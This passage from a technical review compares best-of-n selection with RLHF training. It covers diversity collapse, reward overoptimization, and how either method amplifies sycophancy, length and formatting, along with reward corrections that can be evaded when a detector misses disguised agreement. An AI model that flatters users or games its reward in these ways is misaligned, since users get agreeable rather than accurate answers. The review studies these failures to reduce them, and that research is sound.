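The trained policy gave almost the same summary each time it was given the same post, yet its summaries of different posts were as varied as the base policy's. Diversity across prompts can therefore change little even when diversity across repeated runs almost disappears. The figures that would show whether repeated runs of best-of-64 converge are missing.

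In the LLaMA summarization experiment, raising the KL penalty for moving away from the base policy reduced both performance and run-to-run diversity. Kirk and colleagues also ran initial tests on general instructions and saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect that the diversity measures work poorly on long answers, and note that the trained policies' answers tended to be longer.

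Verma and colleagues compared the type-token ratio of best-of-2 and single responses across a dataset. The responses carried watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that let software recognise generated text. With two watermarking methods, selection raised the ratio by about 3% for Llama-3.1-8B and lowered it by 4 to 6% for Phi-3-mini.

We can learn little about large pools from these results. At n = 2, no response can become more than twice as likely, and a template that starts at 5% can reach at most 9.75%. The changes may also be due to differences in length. If vocabulary grows with the square root of the amount of text, selecting responses that are 6% shorter would raise the ratio by about 3%. Verma and colleagues suggest that choosing between two candidates can restore words that watermarking suppresses, an effect that ordinary best-of-n wouldn't have.

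A better experiment would draw 1,024 responses to each prompt, divide them at random into 16 pools of 64, and compare the 16 winners with 16 unselected responses. The same responses would also provide 64 pools of 16. Using the 500 prompts in Kirk and colleagues' evaluation would take 512,000 responses. Counting shared openings and sequences of tactics among the winners would show whether they converge in structure as well as in wording.

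### Some pools have little variety to begin with

Best-of-n may change little because the candidates are already alike. *NoveltyBench* (2025) counts how many of a model's ten answers to an open-ended prompt are functionally different, not just worded differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 1.94 different answers, and Claude 3 Opus averaged 2.04. With so few alternatives, selection mostly chooses between wordings of the same idea.

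Training before selection accounts for much of this narrowness. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) found that instruction tuning sharply reduced base models' diversity, which limited how much small models could gain from drawing several responses. The stage at which diversity falls seems to depend on the task. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured the diversity of repeated answers at successive stages of training. On creative writing prompts, the adjusted score for distinct n-grams fell from 1.16 to 1.02 during supervised fine-tuning, and preference training changed it little. On one set of news summaries, the largest drop came during DPO, from 0.99 to 0.77.

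Best-of-n also helps less when the samples are similar. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) varied the prompts to produce more diverse solutions. The gains from best-of-n disappeared when the variations were close rephrasings of the question, because the model then approached the question in much the same way each time.

Less varied output can still be more useful, because some of the variety that selection removes is bad answers. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* proposes counting diversity only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. Suppose 20% of a model's story ideas are usable. Ten unselected ideas contain two usable ones on average. A pool of 16 contains at least one usable idea 97% of the time, so if the reward model reliably ranks usable ideas first, ten runs of best-of-16 give nearly ten usable ideas. Even if half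 of those are repeats, the user has about five different usable ideas instead of two.

### When convergence does harm

Convergence is harmless when a question has one correct answer and the reward model ranks it first. A hundred people asking for the boiling point of water at sea level should receive the same number. But if the reward model scores a popular misconception highest, selecting from a larger pool returns it more consistently, so agreement between runs isn't evidence of correctness.

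A person who receives a good story can't tell whether thousands of others received a similar one. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a story, and the plot that the reward model always scores highest appears in 5% of single samples. About 50 people get that plot without selection, and about 960 get it with best-of-64. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that models already reuse characteristic names, such as Elara in Gemma's stories. It also cites a study that traced a recurring character called Elias and his lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one model's training data. These patterns come from training rather than best-of-n, but selection would strengthen them if the reward model scored such stories higher.

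People's own work converges too, so the relevant baseline is how similar their ideas would be without a model. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) proposes measuring how much more crowded ideas become than this baseline when many people use the same model.

On contested questions, a small difference in average reward can give one position a clear majority of the selected answers. Suppose half of the base policy's answers argue for each side, and the reward model scores one side 0.2 standard deviations higher on average. That side wins 56% of direct comparisons, but it makes up 62% of selected answers at n = 64 and 66% at n = 1,024. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers that explain both positions, the selected answers may instead converge on balanced overviews, which is less troubling. Convergence is a more serious problem for researchers who use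 language models to simulate the range of opinions in a population, because the differences between answers are their data. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* addresses this setting.

Repeatedly training a model on its own selected responses can turn weak selection into strong selection. Suppose a developer trains a model on best-of-4 winners and it learns to reproduce their distribution exactly. Best-of-4 from the new model is then equivalent to best-of-16 from the original, because each of the four candidates is equivalent to a best-of-4 winner from the original. After three rounds the equivalent pool is 64, and after five it is 1,024. If the selector always prefers a template that appears in 5% of the original model's responses, the template's share would reach 19% after one round, 56% after two and 96% after three. Real models don't learn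 a distribution exactly, so these figures are only a guide. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) cites evidence that expert iteration, which trains models this way, produces the same narrow range of solutions as PPO and GRPO.

Mixing in original data limits the effect. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) cites work showing that real data helps stabilise repeated retraining, although the model still moves away from the original distribution when people select the synthetic data by preference. In the template example, if half of each round's data came from the original distribution, the template's share in the trained model would level off at about 49%.

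Using more than one reward function can also preserve variety. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that, under certain conditions, retraining on data selected by several reward functions converges to a mixture of the responses that different functions favour, even without real data. The functions have to disagree about which responses are best, because functions that all favour the same template would preserve little variety.

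## How do best-of-n responses differ from those of a policy trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning can make a rare trait far more common than best-of-n can with an ordinary number of samples, because training changes the base policy instead of choosing among its responses. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with PPO, using a reward model that favoured bold text, and the share of its responses with bold text rose from 0.37% to 22.7%. Best-of-n would need at least 70 samples per prompt to reach that share, even if the reward model always ranked bold responses first. The two methods can also move a trait in opposite directions. Best-of-n with the reward model for Claude 2 made responses less likely to repeat a user's mistake, but Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes during its training.

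### Training responds to scores, selection to ranks

RLHF usually tries to maximize average reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the base policy. The optimal policy multiplies the base probability of each response by e^(λr)/Z, where r is the response's reward and λ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Z is the base policy's average of e^(λr), which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Algorithms such as PPO only approximate this optimal policy.

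The mean of a trait g under the ideal policy is therefore E[g·e^(λr)]/E[e^(λr)]. Subtracting the original mean gives Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues:

change in the mean of g = Cov(g, e^(λr)) / E[e^(λr)].

This has the same form as their Theorem 3 for best-of-n, with e^(λr) in place of U^(n−1). The exponential depends on how far apart the scores are, while the quantile U depends only on their order.

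Suppose that 1% of responses have a trait and score 3, while the other 99% have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-16 returns a response with the trait 14.9% of the time, and the ideal trained policy with λ = 1 does so 10.6% of the time. If responses with the trait score 10 instead, the best-of-16 rate stays at 14.9% because they already ranked first, but the trained policy's rate rises to 99.2%.

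When optimization is weak, e^(λr) is close to 1 + λr, so the change is roughly λ × Cov(g, r). For a yes-or-no trait, the direction of this change depends only on the reward tilt, whereas best-of-n can shift the trait against the tilt. In the earlier example with a tilt of 4 points against the trait, light training would make the trait rarer, although best-of-4 makes it more common.

The two methods are more alike when rewards follow a bell curve. Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-n by an exponential weighting with strength

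λ = (√(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π) / (2√(2 log n))) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of reward. For n = 16 this is 1.60/σ, which would raise the average reward by 1.60 standard deviations. Best-of-16 actually raises it by 1.77. The match is closer at n = 1,024, with 3.12 against 3.25. The spread still differs, because exponential weighting leaves the standard deviation of a bell curve unchanged and best-of-16 nearly halves it.

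### A correct ranking is enough for selection but not for training

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model which ranks every pair of responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-n. The same reward model can be a poor choice for reinforcement learning. If it gives almost the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce, the training signal is weak and the policy improves very slowly.

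Reward variance is the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt. As the average reward variance falls, the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of that average. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound on training time rises tenfold.

To test the idea, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with the reward model ArmoRM standing in for true quality. They made a perfectly accurate but unhelpful reward model by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They also trained five imperfect reward models. These correctly ranked only 59 to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses, but their scores had three to six times the variance of the perfectly accurate model's.

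True quality rose more slowly with the shrunken scores than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), an imperfect reward model worked better than ArmoRM's own scores. With longer training, gains from the imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse, so accuracy still matters, especially when optimization is strong.

Shrinking the scores would not have affected best-of-n, which uses only their ranking. If a reward model ranks responses well but its largest score differences come from formatting, the size of those differences won't affect best-of-n, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning should learn the formatting especially quickly.

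### Equal KL, equal win rate or equal reward?

A fair comparison has to hold the strength of optimization fixed, and KL divergence from the base policy is one of several ways to measure it. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) proved that the policy with the highest win rate against the base policy at a given KL divergence weights each response by e^(cU), where U is the response's reward quantile and c sets the strength of optimization.

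Best-of-n comes very close to this optimum. The difference in win rate is largest at n = 2, where it is under one percentage point. At the KL divergence of best-of-16, c is about 17, and the optimal policy's win rate is about 0.01 percentage points higher. These win rates use the reward model's own ranking, so they don't show that best-of-n is close to optimal by human judgment. Being close to this optimum also doesn't stop best-of-n from amplifying a trait that the reward model favours, since any policy that produces higher-ranking responses will tend to produce more of that trait.

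The ideal RLHF policy is optimal in a different sense, because it gets the highest average reward at a given KL divergence. In the earlier example, response length has a standard deviation of 100 words and a correlation of 0.3 with reward. Under the normal approximation, the two methods' effects on length compare as follows.

| Policy | KL (nats) | Gain in average reward (standard deviations) | Win rate against base policy | Added words |
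|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 94.1% | 53 |
| Ideal RLHF, same average reward | 1.56 | 1.77 | 89.4% | 53 |
| Ideal RLHF, same KL | 1.84 | 1.92 | 91.2% | 57 |
| Ideal RLHF, same win rate | 2.45 | 2.21 | 94.1% | 66 |

The trained policy adds 25% more words than best-of-16 when the two have the same win rate, but exactly as many when they have the same average reward. In this idealised setting, the extra length at equal win rate comes entirely from the policy's higher average reward, so a claim that one method lengthens answers more than the other needs to include what was held equal.

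Real training can change length more than this. Gui and colleagues compared best-of-8 with several training methods on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. Best-of-8 achieved a high win rate with little change in average length, while other methods needed a larger change for a similar win rate. They also found large differences in length that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect. Training has to estimate this divergence from a limited number of samples, and a policy trained against the estimate can exploit its errors. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it doesn't use the estimate.

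However, a trained policy doesn't have to behave differently from best-of-n. Gui and colleagues trained a model to imitate best-of-n with a single sample, and it also achieved a high win rate with little change in length. Fine-tuning on the winners alone gave only a marginal improvement, so they added an objective that contrasts the best and worst responses in each pool. Its target is the separation between the two that an exact imitation of best-of-n would produce. For n = 8, this means increasing the logarithm of the ratio of the best response's probability to the worst's by 7 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7), or about 18.1, on average.

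These results don't mean that best-of-n always leaves length alone. As the earlier measurements showed, that depends on the reward model.

### Why PPO uses more KL

Gao and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-n in 2022, using the same proxy and gold reward models for both. For PPO they needed a different curve from the one that fitted best-of-n:

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. The curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they warn that it probably doesn't hold for very small changes to the policy.

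With both methods, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, but it falls more gradually with PPO. With best-of-n, the gain in gold score has vanished by the time KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak, compared with 7.4 times for PPO. PPO also reached its peak at a much higher KL. KL grows roughly with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, but it grew roughly with the square of the number of updates in PPO without a KL penalty, where each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

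Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the two methods, because a policy can move far from the base policy without changing its reward. Suppose the base policy starts half of its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and the reward model scores both equally. A trained policy that always says "Certainly" has moved 0.69 nats with no gain in reward. Ten independent changes of this kind would add up to 6.9 nats, more than the KL of best-of-1,024. Best-of-n adds no KL through such changes, because it changes probabilities only according to reward.

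At equal KL, PPO looks slower than best-of-n both to improve and to overoptimize, but much of that difference disappears when the methods are compared at equal proxy score. In that comparison, PPO at first shows a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but it later reaches a higher peak gold score than best-of-n.

In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without measurably improving the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. The paper cautions that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

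The PPO curve also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score, and the PPO curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. Smaller models and models allowed less KL divergence relied more on simple features such as length. The length of a trained policy's answers may therefore change even if the policy is kept close to its starting point.

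### What training can do that selection cannot

Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the original model. The ideal RLHF policy has no such cap, so it can make a very rare response nearly certain if the score is high enough. In practice, the policy must first produce that response during training. For the simplified policies that Razin and colleagues analyse, their guarantee of fast training weakens in proportion to how rare a good response is at the start.

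Training can also build on its own results. Once an update makes a trait more common, the next batch of responses contains more examples of it for the reward model to score highly. Ordinary best-of-n samples from the same base policy each time.

Finally, reinforcement learning changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt, so a habit learned on one set of prompts can appear on others. Best-of-n leaves the parameters unchanged, so selecting a bulleted answer to one question doesn't affect the answer to the next.

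Zhang and colleagues showed these differences in experiments on formatting. They started with a version of Llama 3 that had been fine-tuned on example conversations and rarely used bold text, then trained it with a reward model biased towards bold text and lists. Offline DPO used pairs of responses from the starting model, while iterative DPO drew new responses from the latest model in each of three rounds. Both methods used the same number of reward model queries.

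| Model | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Even offline DPO, trained on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses to each prompt, amplified bold text more than best-of-5 selection could. The trained model used bold in 4.2% of single responses, while best-of-5 from the starting model could return it at most 1.8% of the time. Training on the contrast between high- and low-scoring responses can therefore make a trait more common than it is among the high-scoring ones.

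Drawing new responses made the effect much stronger. After its first round, with 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did after 60,000. Two more rounds raised bold text to 26.9%. Best-of-n would need at least 85 samples per prompt to match that.

After training on prompts from UltraFeedback, the models also used more formatting on new prompts from AlpacaEval.

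These figures can't be compared directly with the same paper's best-of-n results, because the base policy for those results was a different version of Llama 3 that already used a lot of formatting. A direct comparison would require applying best-of-n to the model in the first row of the table.

The deliberately biased reward model probably explains part of the increase, but similar changes occurred without it. Zhang and colleagues also measured two public models trained from the same starting point, using reward models fitted to larger preference datasets. Their styles differed, so reinforcement learning doesn't produce one characteristic style. The model trained with iterative DPO used bold text in 41.5% of responses and lists in 48.7%, while the one trained with PPO used bold text in only 7.9% but lists in 57.4%.

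Even with more formatting, the length-controlled win rate rose in every case, but the benchmark's judge also favours formatting. Mathematical accuracy improved slightly under both kinds of DPO but fell by 3.3 points under PPO, which suggests that PPO had drawbacks that the win rate didn't measure.

Long answers are an older and better-documented effect of training. Zhang and colleagues cite several papers on it, including Singhal and colleagues' *A Long Way to Go* (2023), which investigates correlations with length in RLHF. The PPO answers that approached the maximum length and the trained summaries that doubled in length, both described earlier, are further examples. Best-of-n can't produce answers this long unless the base policy already writes them.

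### Sycophancy during training

The closest comparison for sycophancy comes from Sharma and colleagues, who studied best-of-n and reinforcement learning with the same reward model. Best-of-n made responses less likely to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem, but both this mimicry and feedback sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

Both cases used the same reward model, so it alone can't explain the difference. But the starting model and the prompts differed as well as the method. Best-of-n selected from the responses of a helpful-only version of Claude 1.3 to the test prompts themselves, while Claude 2 was trained from a different model on a broad mix of prompts. Claude 2 may have learned to agree with users on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and then done the same when asked about poems. Sharma and colleagues didn't test this explanation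 and left the interaction between reward model and method for future work.

In a second training run, which trained a 52-billion-parameter model against a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy increased, while mimicry showed no clear trend. Only feedback sycophancy increased in both training runs and under best-of-n.

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it during training. That didn't happen, which suggests the penalty was weak or applied only to some prompts.

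A similar problem arose in a deployed product in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became excessively sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, the company attributed such a change to post-training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. This supports the idea that optimizing for immediate approval can increase sycophancy outside the laboratory, but it is a developer's explanation of one release, not an experiment that changed only the reward.

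### Does preference training deserve most of the blame?

Sycophancy may come mostly from the stages before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured it at each stage of training in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small model families whose developers had released the intermediate versions. After pretraining, some of these models went through mid-training on a smaller, higher-quality dataset. Next came supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, and then preference training.

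Sycophancy was measured on three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The opinion benchmark measures how often the model sides with the user's stated view, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as validating users who are in the wrong or accepting a doubtful premise.

| Benchmark | Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
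|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
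| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average, but the average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. Social sycophancy rose much more earlier in training, by 27 to 35 points between the end of pretraining and the end of supervised fine-tuning, while the rate at which models gave up correct answers fell. Supervised fine-tuning didn't always cause that fall. In SmolLM3, it raised the rate from 24.5% after mid-training to 53.4%.

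Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data by measuring how strongly each dataset activated an internal pattern associated with agreeing with the user. In all three families, the four datasets with the strongest activation came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. But within the preference pairs, the preferred responses activated the pattern more than the rejected ones, so the data did encourage some sycophancy, even though the benchmarks often showed no increase.

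This study doesn't directly test reinforcement learning against a reward model. The preference stage used DPO for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and a related method called APO for SmolLM3. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning was in OLMo 3, whose agreement with stated opinions rose by 11.7 points during a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Sycophancy can therefore increase even when the reward doesn't come from human preferences.

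Preference training may also have had an indirect influence, because many of the examples used for supervised fine-tuning were written by larger models that had gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace this influence because the larger models' training data isn't public. They also caution that their results may not apply to larger models or other model families.

These earlier stages determine how common sycophancy is in the responses that best-of-n selects from. After supervised fine-tuning, SmolLM3 sided with the user's stated opinion 91.8% of the time. Selection could therefore raise the rate by at most 8.2 percentage points, but could lower it by much more if the reward model favoured independent answers.

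## Can the reward be corrected so that larger pools do not amplify these traits?

A correction can stop the trait it targets from growing with n, at least in pools of ordinary size. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, subtracted a sycophancy penalty from a reward model's scores. Feedback sycophancy then fell as n rose to 32, whereas it had risen with the original scores. They did not measure whether the selected answers stayed as good. None of the corrections described here has been shown to hold a trait steady in pools of hundreds of responses while preserving quality.

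### Subtracting a penalty

Ensembles reduce errors without anyone having to name them. A penalty targets one trait, which someone must first measure in each response:

corrected score = reward − c × trait.

Best-of-n then ranks the pool by the corrected score. In the earlier example, length has a standard deviation of 100 words and a within-prompt correlation of 0.3 with reward. If the reward has a standard deviation of 1 point, subtracting 0.003 points per word removes the correlation. Under the normal approximation, average length stays the same at every n, and selection keeps 95% of the original gain in reward.

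The value of c has to come from responses to the same prompt. If a developer set the penalty to cancel AllenAI-Llama-8B's pooled correlation of 0.37, the selected responses in the earlier 200-word example would be about 56 words shorter than average at n = 64, compared with 9 words shorter without correction.

Some length terms make answers longer. Ichihara and colleagues call their method Sentence Length Regularized best-of-n, and rank responses by

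reward − β/|y|,

where |y| is the number of tokens and β sets the strength. Short responses lose more under this formula. With β = 20, a 50-token response loses 0.4 points and a 200-token response loses 0.1. The researchers wanted to counteract their base policy's tendency to give short responses a higher probability, which had weakened another of their methods.

Tests of the formula used 128 responses per prompt, five reward models and three sets of prompts, with a sixth reward model as the judge. The selected answers won between 49.9% and 54.8% of comparisons with plain best-of-n, so quality by this measure stayed the same or improved slightly. With one of the five reward models, longer answers among the top five candidates tended to get higher scores from the judge. But the judge may also favour length, and the method does not help a developer who wants shorter answers.

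### A penalty for sycophancy

A program can count a response's words exactly but can only estimate its sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a sycophancy score from a reward model's internal activations. They used about 400 labelled examples, including survey questions, film reviews and comments on poems. Training only on the survey questions taught the probe to penalise all agreement, so they added examples in which agreeing with a correct user counted as non-sycophantic. The probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

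They scaled the penalty so that it varied three quarters as much as the reward among responses to the same poem. Then they had the language model OpenChat-3.5 write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and selected among the comments with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model. As judged by GPT-4, feedback sycophancy rose with n when the original scores were used for selection and fell when the corrected scores were used.

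GPT-4 was separate from the probe, so the evidence of improvement didn't rely on the probe's own scores. The result may still be specific to poems, since some of the training examples were also comments on poems. With a smaller reward model, Starling-RM, selecting by the original scores already reduced sycophancy as n grew, and adding the penalty reduced it further.

Papadatos and Freedman left the trade-off with performance for future work, but the normal approximation gives a rough estimate. If the penalty and the reward are uncorrelated within a prompt, a penalty of this size leaves 80% of the usual gain in the original reward. Corrected best-of-32 would reach about the same average reward as plain best-of-13. Some of the lost reward may have been reward for sycophancy, so the loss in real quality could be smaller.

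### The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising

Shapira and colleagues derive the size of the penalty instead of choosing it. Their Theorem 6 applies to a prompt on which the user is wrong and to responses that either agree or don't. Among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, it finds the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy. Training produces that policy if every agreeing response loses

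penalty = max(0, (1/λ) × log(M₁/M₀)),

where λ is the strength of optimization, as before. M₁ is the base policy's average of e^(λr) over agreeing responses, and M₀ is the same average over the other responses.

Suppose that 20% of responses agree with the user. Half of these score 3 and half score 1, while every correction scores 2. Both groups average 2, so there is no reward tilt. With λ = 1, M₁ is (e³ + e¹)/2 = 11.40 and M₀ is e² = 7.39. Ordinary RLHF would raise agreement from 20% to 27.8%. The formula gives a penalty of log(11.40/7.39) = 0.43, which brings agreement back to exactly 20%. With λ = 2, the required penalty is 0.66, so a penalty that works for weak optimization can be too small for stronger optimization.

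The theorem is about KL-regularized training, and its penalty can have no effect under best-of-n. In the example, the penalty of 0.43 lowers the scores of agreeing responses to 2.57 and 0.57. The better agreeing responses still rank above every correction, so best-of-n returns the same answers as before. Agreement still rises to 34% at n = 4 and 81% at n = 16. Any penalty above 1 would rank every correction above every agreeing response and nearly eliminate agreement.

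The formula carries over in one simple case, when the scores of agreeing and correcting responses follow bell curves of the same width. The penalty then equals the difference between their averages at every λ. Subtracting it makes the two distributions identical, so selection no longer favours either kind at any n. If the agreeing scores vary more widely, no fixed penalty works for all n, because agreeing responses eventually dominate the top of the ranking.

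The theorem also requires a separate penalty for each prompt. Shapira and colleagues think this would take too many resources at scale and is unlikely to generalise well to new prompts, so they propose a single penalty across all prompts that keeps average agreement from rising. Agreement could still increase on some prompts if it fell on others. The penalty must also be switched off when the user is right, which requires a way to tell when that is the case. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction in an experiment.

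### Training the reward model to separate quality from format

Other methods change the reward model itself. Zhang and colleagues adapted ODIN, Chen and colleagues' 2024 method for separating length from quality. The reward model has two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for format. During training, their sum has to predict which response the labeller preferred. An extra loss term pushes the correlation with a format count, such as the number of bold words, towards zero for the quality head and as high as possible for the format head. The format head should then capture the reward for bold text, and the developer can discard that head.

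Zhang and colleagues write in both the preprint and the version published at the ACL conference in 2025 that they evaluated only the format head. This is probably a mistake, because the loss trains that head to follow formatting as closely as possible. The corrected reward model had almost no preference for formatting and high accuracy on unrelated tasks, as one would expect from the quality head.

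Bold text appears in only about 2% of the training responses, and a batch with no bold text gives no usable correlation. The researchers therefore grouped the pairs by whether they contained the pattern and skipped the extra term when no pair in a batch did. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the formatted version of otherwise identical responses, and its accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench, excluding pairs that formatting might have influenced.

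| Correction | Bold preferred | Lists preferred | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Two heads, bold only, no grouping | 56.0% | not reported | 84.2% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| Two heads, bold only, grouping | 54.5% | not reported | 98.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| Two heads, bold and lists, grouping | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
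| Deleting pairs with formatted responses | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |

Grouping removed nearly all of the two-headed model's preference for formatting and barely reduced its accuracy. Deleting the formatted examples removed the preference just as well, but it also removed 57% of the training pairs, and accuracy fell in all four categories.

These results don't show what would happen to bold text or lists as n grows. The best-of-n experiment described earlier used other reward models, and lists became more common even with one that had no measurable preference for them in the paired test. The extra term in the loss may also target the wrong correlation. It compares preferred responses with each other across different prompts, and rejected responses likewise, but best-of-n depends on differences between responses to the same prompt.

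### Other ways to change the score

Bias fitting, the length correction by Zhao and colleagues, uses their fitted curve of reward against length instead of a constant penalty per word. With their Gemma 2 reward model, it shortened the responses selected at n = 8 by 29%, but a result at one pool size can't show whether length still grows with n after the correction.

Causal regularization, another approach from 2025, adds a training penalty when scores depend on a trait that should be irrelevant. Its developers tested it by ranking 50 responses per prompt. This is closer to best-of-n than a test on pairs, because it can show whether responses with the trait cluster near the top.

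Null-space projection, which researchers applied to reward models in 2026, removes a trait from the activations that the reward is computed from. Suppose that the reward is v·h, where h is the vector of final activations and v contains the reward model's weights. If the trait corresponds to a direction w of length 1, the projection replaces h with h − (w·h)w. The reward becomes

r − (v·w)(w·h).

This correction is also a linear-probe penalty. It subtracts the probe's reading, w·h, multiplied by v·w, which the reward model's weights determine. This cancels only what the reward model adds for the trait directly. If lists correlate at 0.3 with covering more points, and coverage correlates at 0.5 with reward, lists can still correlate at 0.15 with the corrected reward. At n = 64, selection would then raise the number of lists by 0.35 standard deviations.

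Shinoda and colleagues developed CIRM, which changes the activity of neurons associated with a trait while the reward model is scoring a response. It needs no retraining, and they measured its effect on selection in pools of five. In the earlier results for FsfairX, its correction for length raised accuracy on pairs where the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, but lowered it almost as much on pairs where the correct answer did, so the average of the two accuracies rose only from 69% to 70%.

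### When one correction strengthens another bias

OffsetBias, one of the reward models in the earlier formatting tests, is a version of FsfairX that Park and colleagues fine-tuned in 2024 on data designed to remove several biases. Formatting was not one of them. The preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5% but remained strong. The preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%, an increase too large to be chance with 200 pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to the lack of an explicit correction for format. They don't explain why the preference for lists grew.

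Penalizing one trait can also amplify another, even if the reward model treats other traits as it did before. In the Reddit data that Lamparth and colleagues analysed, responses that endorsed the poster were shorter than the others. On prompts like these, a length penalty would raise the relative scores of endorsements, so selecting from larger pools could return more of them.

Linear corrections can also fail because the bias isn't linear. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that. Subtracting 0.01 points for every token cancels the bonus for short answers. But a 200-token answer loses one point more than a 100-token answer, although both received the same bonus. With this correction, larger pools would favour shorter answers even when the longer ones were slightly better.

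### Why a corrected score can fail again in larger pools

A corrected score favors any response in which the detector underestimates the trait. Such responses may be too rare to matter in small pools, but a larger pool is more likely to contain one. Shapira and colleagues warn about this problem for sycophancy, because a response can endorse the user's view through selective framing without stating agreement.

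Suppose the user is wrong, and 20% of responses agree openly, 1% agree in a way the detector misses, and 79% correct the user. The original reward model ranks both kinds of agreement above correction. After the penalty, open agreement ranks last, but undetected agreement still ranks first.

| n | Open agreement | Missed agreement | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 21% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
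| 16 | 0% | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| 64 | 0% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| 1,024 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Researchers who compared n = 1 with n = 16 would find that the correction had reduced agreement, but from n = 24 onwards, agreement is more common than it was without selection. If they measured agreement with the detector used for the penalty, they would find almost none at n = 4 or above.

Ordinary measurement error can also make a correction look better than it is. Suppose that reward equals quality plus 0.5 times the trait, and that a detector's reading equals the trait plus an error. Quality, the trait and the error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 times the reading from the reward keeps the true average of the trait constant at every n. But the average reading falls by 0.28 at n = 64 and 0.39 at n = 1,024, because selection favours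 responses whose readings are too low.

### Plotting each trait before choosing n

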